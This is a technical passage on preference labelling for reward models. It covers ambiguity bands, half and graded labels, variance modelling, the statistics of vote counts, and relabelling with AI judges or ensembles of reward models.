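Individual votes help only if the model can use them differently from their average. Zhang and colleagues' solution is to predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward and a variance. The model treats the reward that an annotator gives a response as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The annotator's answer then depends on the difference between the two rewards:

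- below 0.5 in either direction, a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5, a slight preference
- 1.5 or more, a significant preference

Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it. It also assumes that an annotator's rewards for similar responses are positively correlated, and bases the correlation on how many annotators called the pair a tie.

The model can separate indifference from disagreement even when responses A and B have equal mean rewards. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will report a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split evenly between A and B. A single soft label would be 0.5 in both cases, because A and B are equally popular.

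On MultiPref, this model scored 0.615 at detecting divisive pairs, compared with 0.458 for the majority-vote Bradley-Terry model. It predicted which response annotators preferred about as accurately as that model did (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.582 at detecting divisive pairs. An earlier way of training such models, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences and treats the two responses' rewards as independent, did worse on both measures, with an accuracy of only 53.3% on MultiPref.

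The best result on HelpSteer2, 0.648, came from a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It classifies a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. It would still rank a random divisive pair below a random non-divisive one about 35% of the time. A designer could therefore use it to select pairs for further votes, but should not rely on it to decide what a half label means.

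### Why a variance needs extra labels

If judges can only answer A or B, a model cannot reliably learn the variances. Fang and colleagues analyse a model in which each response has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function. If the means are equal, the numerator is zero and the result is 0.5 whatever the variances. We therefore can't tell from a half label on such a pair whether people are indifferent or divided. Other comparisons can provide some information about relative variances, but multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every mean, doesn't change any of the predictions.

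Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 help here because they set a scale for the differences. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. One records whether a response exceeds a low quality threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then:

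s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. For response X, 84% of judges place it above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one. For response Y, the shares are 60% and 40%. Both responses have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is about 1 for X and about 3.9 for Y. If judges compared X with Y, the model would predict an even split. The anchors show that opinions of Y vary much more. They also fix the overall level of the rewards, so a model can distinguish two bad responses from two good ones.

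Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B reward models on vote shares and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer. After training on MultiPref, ordinary Bradley-Terry scored 71.7%, the mean-and-variance model without anchors 73.2%, and a version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash 80.4%. After training on HelpSteer3, another dataset with several votes per pair, the three models scored 79.4%, 78.7% and 83.8%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model was about one point worse than Bradley-Terry after training on MultiPref and half a point better after training on HelpSteer3.

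Knowing the variance also lets a designer penalise divisive responses. Fang and colleagues scored each response by a low quantile of its reward distribution instead of its mean. At the 16th percentile, for example, X would score about −1 and Y about −3.9, so X would win even though their means are equal. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, using lower quantiles led to picks that a separate, stronger reward model scored higher.

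These results are weaker evidence for variance modelling than they appear, because the baselines did not receive the anchors, which came from language models or from another reward model. Some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge, which a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels could also do.

The source of the anchors also makes the variance harder to interpret. In the theory, different people would put the same response on different sides of a threshold, but in the experiments, an automated judge scored each response and the researchers cut those scores at two quantiles. The anchors therefore contain no disagreement between people, and the variance they help to estimate may partly reflect how hard the automated score is to predict.

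## How wide to make the ambiguity band

A wide ambiguity band protects the reward model from arbitrary labels on close pairs, but it erases small but real differences. Which effect matters more depends on how many judgements the model can learn from.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. The correct reward difference is then the log-odds of 60%, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training on a half label moves the difference toward 0, which is too low by 0.41 regardless of which judges voted. Training on n votes as hard labels instead moves it toward the log-odds of the vote share. These are about right on average, but they vary from one sample of votes to the next, with a variance of roughly 1/(0.24n), where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4.

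The half label's squared error is 0.41², or about 0.16. Hard labels have an expected squared error of 0.42 with ten votes, which is worse than the half label, and 0.04 with a hundred votes, which is better. The two break even at about 25 votes.

Log-odds are a poor yardstick when there are very few votes, since three votes for A and none for B would give an infinite value. Measuring the error in the label itself avoids this. It also has a direct meaning in training, where a label that is 0.1 too low makes the gradient 0.1 too high, whatever the model predicts. If the true preference rate is p, the half label has a squared error of (p − 0.5)² and n votes have an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. These are equal when:

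|p − 0.5| = 0.5 / √(n + 1)

| Votes | Preference rates where a half label has the smaller error | Half-width as a reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% to 85% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 33% to 67% | 0.69 |
| 24 | 40% to 60% | 0.41 |
| 99 | 45% to 55% | 0.20 |

The band should therefore narrow as judgements accumulate, and four times as many votes roughly halve it.

A large dataset of similar comparisons needs a narrower band than the first row of the table suggests, even if it has only one vote per pair, as most preference datasets do. A reward model also learns about a pair from votes on similar pairs, so n should include those votes too, though it is hard to say how many there are. If a thousand similar pairs all have a true rate of 60%, the noise in their votes mostly cancels out. Replacing those votes with half labels would make every label wrong in the same direction,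 so the errors would not cancel.

The calculation also assumes that the designer knows a pair is close but not which option people favour. A designer who knew that 60% of people preferred one option would use a label of 0.6 for it. Every rule for setting the width therefore needs some measure of closeness besides the vote, such as a rating, a simulator's reward or the scores of an earlier model. Christiano and colleagues didn't need a number because they gave their judges a tie button, and each judge decided how close a pair had to be to count as a tie.

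### Rounding to the nearest label

If a designer has a good estimate of the preference rate but wants to use only the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest label has the smallest squared error, so the edges of the band are at 25% and 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these edges correspond to reward differences of −1.10 and 1.10, since ln 3 = 1.10. At a rate of 70%, a label of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.04 and a label of 1 has 0.09, and at 80% these errors are reversed.

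These edges make a narrower band than the 15% and 85% in the table for a single vote, because rounding always puts the hard label on the correct side, while a single vote on an 80% pair goes the wrong way a fifth of the time. The vote's expected squared error is 0.16, which is worse than the half label's 0.09. Edges at 25% and 75% therefore suit hard labels that come from a reliable estimate, but a designer who will use one person's vote outside the band has reason to widen it.

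The figure of 1.10 depends on the scale of the scores, as resting points do, and on which labels are available. Adding labels of 0.25 and 0.75 would narrow the range for the half label to 37.5%–62.5%, which would reduce the figure to a reward difference of 0.51.

If the estimate comes from an earlier reward model, the designer should first check that the model's probabilities are accurate. A model overtrained on hard labels may predict 90% for pairs that people split 70 to 30. A half-width of 1.10 on that model's scores would miss many pairs that belong in the band.

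### Using the judge's own error

For single items, the natural measure of closeness is the distance between a rating and the cut-off. How much that distance means depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose a judge gives an item a rating s, the cut-off is c, and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation SD. If every true quality was equally likely beforehand (a flat prior), the chance that the item really lies above the cut-off is:

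P(above the cut-off) = Φ((s − c) / SD)

This chance is 25% or 75% when the rating is 0.67 standard deviations (SD) from the cut-off, so the rounding rule gives a half-width of 0.67 SD. On the scale from 1 to 7 with a cut-off at 4, a judge with an SD of 1 would have a half-width of 0.67, and only a rating of 4 would receive a half label. With an SD of 1.5, the half-width would be 1.01, just wide enough for ratings of 3 and 5 to receive half labels too.

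Designers can estimate the SD by having judges rate some items twice without seeing their earlier answers. Each rating has its own error, so the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.41 SD. Dividing the median gap between repeated ratings by 1.41 gives the half-width directly. For example, a median gap of 15 points would give a half-width of about 11 points. If a team derives preferences by subtracting one rating from another, the difference includes both errors, so its half-width is 0.95 SD.

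If the judges' errors are independent, averaging the ratings of four judges halves the SD and therefore the width of the band. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share, and repeated ratings from one judge would not reveal it.

Assuming a flat prior can matter a lot. Suppose the items' true quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's SD is also 1. An item rated 4 then has an expected quality of 4.5, because the low rating is partly due to the judge's error, and a 76% chance of lying above the cut-off of 4. The band now runs from 2.05 to 3.95, centred on 3 instead of 4, so a rating equal to the cut-off falls just outside it. Most collections of model responses are not spread evenly over the scale, so a designer should probably check where the ratings cluster before placing the band symmetrically around the cut-off.

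Kong and Yang (2023) in effect assume that the ambiguity band is empty. Their theoretical analysis, *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, covers feedback in which people label single actions as good or bad. An action counts as good if the chance of a "good" label is above 50%, and they assume that this chance is always more than a margin Δ away from 50%. If an expert labels every action correctly at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3. Without such a margin, the problem can become arbitrarily hard.

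Majority voting needs far more votes when the correct answer is only slightly more common than the wrong one. If 80% of answers are correct, a majority of seven independent votes is right 97% of the time. If 55% are correct, it takes about 270 votes to reach 95%. Real datasets contain such close items, so a designer cannot assume that every item is at least some margin Δ away from an even split. The designer can, however, use Δ to define the ambiguity band. A Δ of 0.25 puts the edges at 25% and 75%.

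### Scaling the band with returns

In simulated control tasks, the designer knows the true reward and can compute exactly how far apart two segments are. A fixed threshold is still hard to reuse, because each task has its own reward scale. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold in B-Pref to how well the agent currently performs:

half-width = (H / T) × average return × 0.1

Here H is the number of steps in a segment, T is the number in a full episode, and the return is the total true reward over an episode. Multiplying the average return by H/T gives the reward the current policy collects in a typical segment, and the half-width is a tenth of that.

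If segments last 50 steps and episodes last 1,000, a typical segment earns 30 when the agent's average return is 600, and the half-width is 3. When the average return reaches 900, these rise to 45 and 4.5. A pair of segments that earn 40 and 44 would get a hard label at the first stage and a half label at the second. The system stores each label when the simulated judge gives it, so one training set can contain both kinds of label for the same difference in reward.

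This band widens as training goes on, although the trade-off above suggests narrowing it as judgements accumulate. Lee and colleagues' formula was meant to model what a person might fail to notice, not to find the label that trains the best reward model. Using it amounts to assuming that people notice differences in proportion to the amounts compared. Lee and colleagues used 0.1 in all of their experiments, so their returns do not show whether a wider or narrower band would have done better.

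A designer who borrows the formula for real training data should watch for three problems:

- Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes no comparison between equally long segments, but it raises an average return of 600 to 1,600 and the half-width from 3 to 8.
- If rewards are penalties and the average return is negative, the half-width is negative too, and no pair can ever tie.
- If the reward is at most 1 per step, a 50-step segment can earn at most 50. At an average return of 900, any two segments that both earn more than 45.5 are tied, so the band removes the order among the best behaviour.

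*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows B-Pref's design but applies all five of B-Pref's imperfections to every query instead of one at a time. Each simulated user has its own reward and discards a pair if neither segment reaches a set fraction of that user's mean segment return over a pool of behaviours. Scaling the tie threshold to the mean return over a fixed pool in the same way would stop the band from moving every time the policy improved.

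The difference in return between two segments is also an imperfect measure of how close people find them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people also respond to the situations in which a segment starts and ends. Among pairs with the same difference in true total reward (1 in one group and 2 in another), preferences still correlated with how much the agent's prospects had changed during each segment, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Two clips of a robot might have equal returns because it covers the same distance in both, but few people would call them a tie if one ends with the robot upright and the other with it about to fall.

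### Measuring what people can tell apart

A more direct approach is to show people pairs with known reward differences and see when they start to choose wrongly. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) did this in *S-EPOA* with 1.5-second clips of simulated robots. They labelled 60 pairs themselves for each size of reward difference and compared their choices with the simulator's reward. Their choices matched the reward less often as the difference shrank.

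A designer could use such a curve to set the half-width at the difference where 75% of choices match, which agrees with the rounding rule. Sixty pairs give only a rough estimate of that point, because a measured match rate of 75% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 65% or 85%. The researchers who labelled the pairs also knew the tasks well and had rules for breaking ties. For example, if two four-legged robots moved at the same speed, they chose the one whose body was higher off the ground. People without such rules would probably need larger differences to reach the same match rate, so a band based on the researchers' answers may be too narrow for them.

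In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five participants videos of a simulated four-legged robot next to a reference video. Participants said which of two walking styles was closer to the reference, or that they couldn't decide. Each participant judged the same 105 pairs. The styles varied in body height and tilt. The researchers rescaled both features to run from 0 to 1, calculated each style's distance from the target, and used the difference between the two distances to measure how easy a pair should be. A difference of 0.2 means one robot is about 11 cm further from the target height than the other, if neither is tilted.

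When the difference was small, participants answered "can't decide" on about 60% of pairs. When it was above 0.4, all five participants always chose. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3. Kadokawa and colleagues used these results to set thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a simulated judge.

Those thresholds mark where people can reliably make a choice, and 0.4 is probably too wide for a half label. Between 0.3 and 0.4, some people sometimes declined to choose, but every choice they made was correct, so a half label on all of those pairs would throw away good answers. Even for the closest pairs, participants would have been right at least 62% of the time if they had guessed whenever they couldn't decide (80% of the 40% they decided, plus half of the rest). This forced-choice accuracy must reach 75%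 at a smaller difference than the one at which nobody hesitates.

The researchers then tested how sensitive learning was to the threshold. In simulation, they counted the queries each method needed to bring the robot close to the target posture, up to a limit of 2,000, and averaged five runs. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update and prefers to compare policies that a person could tell apart. Across a wide range of thresholds, it outperformed a baseline that compares clips from a single policy. The advantage shrank at very low thresholds but remained at zero, where the simulated judge can decide every pair. At 0.4, a stripped-down version of DAPPER needed over three times as many queries as the full method, and the methods that use a single policy did not reach the target. At still higher thresholds, DAPPER also failed because there were too few usable pairs.

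This test shows the harm of losing data to a wide band, but it provides little evidence about half labels. DAPPER records undecided pairs as 0.5 but trains its reward model only on the pairs that the judge decided. It uses the undecided pairs to train a separate network that predicts whether a person could tell two policies apart. With half labels, the undecided pairs would still help train the reward model, but they would also push the two rewards in each pair closer together.

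Kadokawa and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, giving it three frames of each video. Because such models rarely choose "can't decide", they prompted GPT-5 to test statistically whether its estimates of height and tilt differed significantly (p < 0.1), and to declare a tie if neither did. This sets the width of the band from the noise in the judge's estimates. GPT-5 left 47% of the baseline's pairs undecided, and only 62% of the labels were correct, compared with 24% and 85% for DAPPER's pairs.

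If a band captures the pairs that a judge can't tell apart, the labels outside it should be accurate. An accuracy of 62% is only a little better than guessing, which suggests that the judge's errors were larger than the test assumed, perhaps because the same mistake affected all three frames. A designer can run the same check on human labels by collecting extra votes on pairs just outside the band.

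A width measured on one task may not carry over to another. The human study varied two features, and Kadokawa and colleagues expect people to find a wider range of pairs indistinguishable when more features vary.

### Tuning on held-out judgements

A designer can use any of these rules to choose a starting width and then tune it by training several reward models on the same data with different half-widths, for example 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and keeping the one that best predicts human judgements left out of training. Models with an explicit tie outcome can instead learn the width along with the rewards.

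The held-out judgements must stay as people gave them. If the designer also applies each model's band to the test data, the test changes with the width. With a wide enough band, every test label would be 0.5, and a reward model that gave every response the same reward would score best.

Average accuracy is a weak guide because most of it comes from easy pairs that are far outside any plausible band. It is better to group the held-out pairs by how close they are and compare cross-entropy loss within each group, though this still takes many votes. If the true preference rate is 60%, a model that correctly predicts 60% has a loss only 0.02 per vote lower than one that predicts 50%. The correct model's advantage takes about 390 votes to reach two standard errors at a true rate of 60%, and about 1,600 at 55%. With a small test set, a designer may be unable to distinguish a half-width of 0.2 from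 one of 0.4, but then the choice probably makes little difference to predictions on those pairs either.

The size of the loss also does not reveal which way the width is wrong. Two other checks help with that.

If the band is too wide, the reward model still separates good options from bad ones but loses the order among the good ones. Good options tend to have similar scores, so most pairs of them fall inside the band, and half labels pull their scores together. This can do more damage than its effect on average accuracy suggests, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring options, where these distinctions matter. The designer can detect this problem by testing on pairs in which both options are good but several judges clearly agree on the better one.

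If the band is too narrow, the model fits arbitrary votes and gives near-identical items noticeably different scores. The designer can test for this by retraining the model with the data in a different order and checking whether the sign of the difference changes, or by scoring a response before and after a trivial rewording. A wider band should reduce the kind of spread that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models showed on the pair about a running routine. If it doesn't, the instability has some other cause.

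Both symptoms can appear in the same model when judges are more reliable on some tasks than on others. A single half-width might be too wide for factual questions, where judges can check the answers, and too narrow for poems. Setting a separate half-width for each type of task would then help more than tuning the shared one further.

### Why uncertain queries fill the band

Human judgements are expensive, so many systems collect them only for the pairs where the reward model's prediction is most uncertain. These tend to be pairs that people also find hard to judge.

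One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest at 50%. By definition, that selects pairs whose predicted reward difference is near zero. Another is disagreement: the system trains several reward models and picks the pairs for which their predicted probabilities vary most. Mu and colleagues show that this also favours close pairs. They assume that each model's estimate of a segment's total reward is the true value plus random error, and that the error is equally large for every segment. The variance of the predicted probabilities is then approximately:

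variance ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = σ(D/t)

D is the true reward difference, and t is a constant above 1 that grows with the size of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, t is 1.34, and the variance is 0.063 for a pair with no true difference, 0.038 when D = 2 and 0.011 when D = 4. The errors in the rewards are the same size in all three cases, but they produce a larger spread in the probabilities when D is near zero because the logistic curve is steepest there.

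The assumption of equal errors is strong. Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement will also select some pairs because they are new. Still, the effect appears in Mu and colleagues' experiments, which used a simulated judge that cannot distinguish close pairs. With disagreement-based selection, the judge could tell apart between 24% and 36% of the selected pairs on four locomotion tasks, so around two thirds to three quarters of the queries fell inside the band.

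Their alternative first trains the agent to perform a range of distinct skills, then compares clips of different skills. It ranks each pair by:

(1 + estimated difference in return) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement and no difference scores 2, while a pair with 0.6 on both scores 2.56, so the method prefers pairs that are uncertain but not too close. The simulated judge could tell apart between 29% and 48% of these pairs. The gain was large for a two-legged walker (from 24% to 46%) but small for a four-legged robot learning to walk (from 36% to 38%).

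Queries that fall in the ambiguity band can still be useful. In B-Pref's four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that selecting uncertain pairs produced more half labels than other selection methods but also led to higher returns. A half label can be very informative when the reward models disagree. If one model predicts an 80% chance that a judge prefers A and another predicts 20%, a half label corrects both, with gradients of +0.3 and −0.3. If both already predict 50%, the same label changes nothing. Entropy-based selection picks pairs like these, and it also did well in this experiment, perhaps because some of its pairs still received hard labels.

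How a system selects pairs therefore affects how wide the band should be. A band that covers a fifth of randomly chosen pairs may cover most of the pairs that an uncertainty rule selects, and so many half labels would compress the reward scale. Designers who use such a rule should check the share of half labels among the selected pairs, and narrow the band or favour more distinct pairs if too few hard labels remain to separate the options.

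## Which value to assign inside the band

The simplest choice is to give every item in the band a label of 0.5. The alternative is a graded value, such as 0.6 for a pair in which people lean slightly towards A. A flat 0.5 doesn't require the designer to know which option people favour, and its resting point is zero on any reward scale. But it treats a pair that people split 74 to 26 like one they split evenly. It also creates a jump at the edge of the band, where a pair at 76% gets a hard label with no resting point.

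Suppose preference rates are spread evenly across a band from 25% to 75%. Labeling every pair 0.5 then gives a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of 14 percentage points. A designer who knew each rate exactly could use the nearest of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 instead, which would cut the mean squared error to a quarter of that. But the designer only has an estimate of each rate, and using it as the label is more accurate than using 0.5 only if the estimate's typical error is less than 14 points.

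The same choice arises for single items. In the earlier example, the scale runs from 1 to 7 with a cut at 4, and the judge's SD is 1.5. A flat band labels ratings of 3, 4 and 5 as 0.5. The formula behind that band, Φ((s − c) / SD), would label them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and would label ratings of 2 and 6 as 0.09 and 0.91.

### Turning words into numbers

Many annotation forms ask how much better the preferred response is, and a designer can assign a fixed numerical label to each answer. Apple did this in its 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, where annotators chose one of four grades.

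| The preferred response is | Label | Resting point | Gradient at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.45 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | −0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.15 |

No pair gets a hard label, so training moves every pair towards a finite reward gap. No pair gets 0.5 either, because the grades did not include a tie. An annotator who saw no difference had to choose one response, and training then moved the two rewards towards a gap of 0.62. Apple chose the four values by hand, giving stronger preferences larger values. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the assignment arbitrary. Apple reports that its labels worked better than the margins in *Llama 2* but gives no figures.

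Apple's annotators also graded each response on its own. They marked whether it had major, minor or no issues with truthfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, and whether its length was right. The reward model learned to predict both the grades and the preference. These grades show when both responses are bad, which a preference label cannot record.

Grades can also be used to weight the loss. HelpSteer2, as Afsharrad and colleagues describe it, multiplies the hard-label loss by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the strength of the preference. Strong preferences then count for more, but even for the weakest ones, the loss keeps pushing the two rewards apart without limit.

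Liu and colleagues propose defining the grades in the annotators' instructions instead of interpreting them afterwards. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think the response is better, and "slightly worse" would mean that 25% do. The designer can then use 0.75 and 0.25 directly as labels. The exact figure matters less than using the same one in the instructions and the loss. The paper's conclusion gives 70% as an example, and its simulated five-grade judge uses 0.8.

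Under this definition, annotators estimate how many people would prefer a response. If two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, the correct response is only slightly better, but nearly everyone would prefer it. An annotator who follows the instructions would therefore choose the top grade, although they would say "slightly better" if they were judging quality. The instructions fit the Bradley-Terry model more closely than a judgment of quality would, because the model's probabilities describe how often people choose a response, not how much they gain from it.

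Annotators would also have to report the population's preference instead of their own. Suppose 75% of people mildly prefer A and 25% mildly prefer B. If they all report their own view, three quarters of the labels are 0.75 and one quarter are 0.25, so the average is 0.625. The resting point is then 0.51 instead of the correct 1.10. The average reaches 0.75 only if the people who prefer B also answer that A is slightly better, and some annotators may find that hard.

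A designer can instead measure the label for a grade such as "slightly better" by showing a sample of the pairs given that grade to a second judge. How often the second judge picks the same response is the single label with the smallest squared error for that grade. The repeat rates from the small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would give labels of 0.59 for "slightly better" and 0.74 for "much better", well below Apple's values for similar words. Such labels still compress the learned gaps, for the same reason that the average above came to 0.625.

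### Counting votes

If several judges vote on a pair, the share who choose A can be the label, with no need to interpret verbal feedback. Seven votes out of ten give a label of 0.7, and the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.85. With cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on the ten votes as separate hard labels, each with a tenth of the weight. The designer therefore has to decide separately whether a pair with ten votes should count for more than a pair with one.

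With few votes, the share is a rough estimate. Three judges can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 70% of people prefer A, three judges will be unanimous 37% of the time, giving a hard label to a pair that belongs in the band.

For pairs spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the vote share needs 11 votes to match the squared error of a flat 0.5. MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, so for the close pairs in those datasets, the raw share is a worse estimate than 0.5. A mixture of the two is better than either. The best weighted average of the vote share and 0.5 is:

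y = (votes for A + 5.5) / (n + 11)

This adds 5.5 imaginary votes to each side. Seven votes out of ten then give 0.60, and three out of three give 0.61. The formula assumes the designer already knows the pair is close. If every preference rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, one imaginary vote on each side is enough, and three out of three gives 0.80.

Adjusted shares, like half labels, have errors that don't cancel across similar pairs. They therefore make more sense when a dataset has few similar pairs, while raw shares make more sense when it has many.

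### Asking an AI judge

Language models can provide graded labels more cheaply. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a designer can ask it which of two responses is better and compare the probabilities of the two answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses labels from an AI judge.

The order of the responses can affect the judge's answer, which is called position bias. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* therefore averages the judge's probability over both orders in its evaluations. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 46% when A comes second. The average is 58%, so A's probability is 12 points above the average when it comes first. Averaging removes this effect but leaves any bias that does not depend on the order, such as a preference for long answers.

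A judge's probability also describes the model's confidence, which can differ from the share of people who agree. A model with consistent tastes might be 95% confident that one poem is better than another even when readers are evenly split. If a judge is generally overconfident, a designer can divide the log-odds of its answers by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to best fit a set of human votes. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't show which pairs people disagree on.

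### Averaging ten reward models

Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, and many have no grades. A designer can still estimate how close a pair is from the patterns in the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues do this with their preference strength, the average margin by which ten reward models, each trained on the data in a different order, score the chosen response above the rejected one. They apply the logistic function to this average and use the result as the label for training a new reward model. In symbols, where r_m is the score from model m:

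μ̂ = (1/10) Σ (r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)) and y = σ(μ̂)

An average difference μ̂ of 1 gives a label of 0.73, and −1 gives 0.27. The rule applies to every pair, so the designer doesn't have to choose a half-width. A designer who wanted to use it only inside a band from 25% to 75% would apply it where μ̂ is between −1.10 and 1.10 and keep hard labels elsewhere.

About 25% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF had a negative average. The rule gives these pairs a label below 0.5, so it favours the response that the crowd worker rejected. Wang and colleagues took a more cautious approach in the group's earlier report, where they softened labels only for pairs with a negative average and added a margin to all pairs. A pair like the one about a running routine, with an average just above zero, would have kept its hard label.

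The paper uses α for the weight on the reversed label in its formula for ordinary label smoothing, but for the weight on the recorded label in its formula for the later rule. Anyone who implements the later rule by substituting σ(μ̂) for α in the smoothing formula would therefore reverse the direction of every label.

The rule ignores how much the ten models disagree. In the earlier report, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation was stable for pairs with averages near the middle of the range and grew towards both extremes, so disagreement between the models does not identify close pairs. A designer could account for the disagreement by applying the logistic function to each model's difference and then averaging the ten probabilities. For an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, this gives a label of about 0.84 instead of 0.88.

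The labels also depend on the scale of the models' scores. Liu and colleagues took labels from a single large reward model whose score gaps produced probabilities bunched near 1. They divided every gap by 20/3, so that a gap of 4 gave a label of 0.65 instead of 0.98. They chose this divisor partly to get enough ties for one of their experiments and partly to make the labels peak between 0.6 and 0.7, because preference strengths in two other datasets suggested that mild agreement is common. A designer would still need to check whether people split about 65 to 35 on the pairs labelled 0.65, because a realistic spread of labels doesn't show that the individual labels are accurate.

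### Models that relabel their own training data

The Fudan rule is circular, because the ten models have trained on the labels they are used to correct. If a worker chose A by accident, every model has had some training to score A higher. Shuffling the data doesn't prevent this, since all ten models trained on the same label. The negative averages on a quarter of the pairs show that the models had not memorised the dataset. If they had, they would return roughly the original hard labels, as a memorising teacher does in knowledge distillation.

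Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the averages identify mistakes. When GPT-4 relabelled the validation set, it agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. But the rule relabels training pairs, and validation pairs normally play no part in training, so this test doesn't measure how much the circularity distorts the labels.

A designer could reduce the problem by training each of the ten models on a random half of the data, then labeling each pair with the average of only the models that had not trained on it, which would be about five. Each model would learn from less data, but training would take about half as much compute. A pair's label would no longer depend on models having memorized its vote, though errors that recur throughout the dataset would remain. If workers often chose the longer response without reading carefully, models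 trained on any half of the data would learn to favor longer responses.

The large reward model in Liu and colleagues' experiments had also trained on the dataset it labelled. They saw this as an advantage because the model would not have to score unfamiliar kinds of response. They are right, and training the model on one half of the data and using it to label the other keeps most of that advantage, because the two halves contain similar pairs.

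### Labels that are right on average

The theorem by Liu and colleagues requires the average label for each pair to equal the population's preference rate. Let z* be the share of the population who prefer A, and Z the label that a randomly chosen judge gives the pair. The labels are unbiased if:

E[Z | the pair] = z*

Labels need to be accurate for each pair, not just on average across the dataset. If a designer labels two pairs 0.5 when their true rates are 58% and 42%, the average is correct but both labels are biased.

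With hard labels, the condition is the usual assumption that a random judge picks A with probability z*. Liu and colleagues call the general version "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. A taste that most people share, such as a liking for long answers, doesn't violate the condition, because it is part of the population's preference. A shared habit in filling in the form can violate it, for example if tired judges click "tie" to avoid reading both responses.

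If everyone who doesn't click "tie" on a form with a tie button picks the response they would have picked anyway, the condition requires the people who do click it to split evenly when forced to choose. Suppose 43% of judges choose A, 27% choose B and 30% declare a tie. The average label is 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.58. If the 30% would split evenly, 58% of people prefer A and the labels are unbiased. If they would favour A by 60 to 40, the true rate is 61% and the labels are biased. A designer can test this by asking some of the people who declared a tie to pick a response anyway.

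Liu and colleagues prove that unbiased labels are possible for any set of allowed values that extends on both sides of z*. If a and b are the allowed values just below and just above z*, a judge can answer b with probability (z* − a) / (b − a), and a otherwise. For a true rate of 0.58 and allowed values of 0, 0.5 and 1, this gives:

P(Z = 1) = (0.58 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.16 and P(Z = 0.5) = 0.84

The average is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.58, as required. Other judges are also unbiased, including the one who never declares a tie and answers 1 with probability 0.58, but all of them are mixtures of two-value rules like these.

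A fixed ambiguity band violates the condition. If the band runs from 25% to 75%, this pair receives 0.5 every time, so its average label is 0.5 instead of 0.58, and training moves the gap towards 0 instead of 0.32. The bias is larger near the edges of the band. A pair at 74% also receives 0.5, which is too low by 0.24. Just outside the band, a pair at 80% with a reliable estimate receives a hard label of 1 every time, which is too high by 0.2.

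Bias is only one part of the error in a label. The table compares five ways of labelling the pair at 58%.

| Labelling method | Average label | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, 0 or 1 | 0.58 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Unbiased judge with 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Unbiased judge with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0 |
| The exact rate | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed band | 0.50 | 0 | 0.006 |

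For a single pair, the fixed band has a smaller error than either unbiased judge, because 0.5 is close to 0.58 and never varies. But averaging over similar pairs reduces variance, not bias, so the unbiased three-value judge becomes more accurate than the fixed band with six such pairs, and single votes do with about 40.

### Why finer labels are harder to overfit

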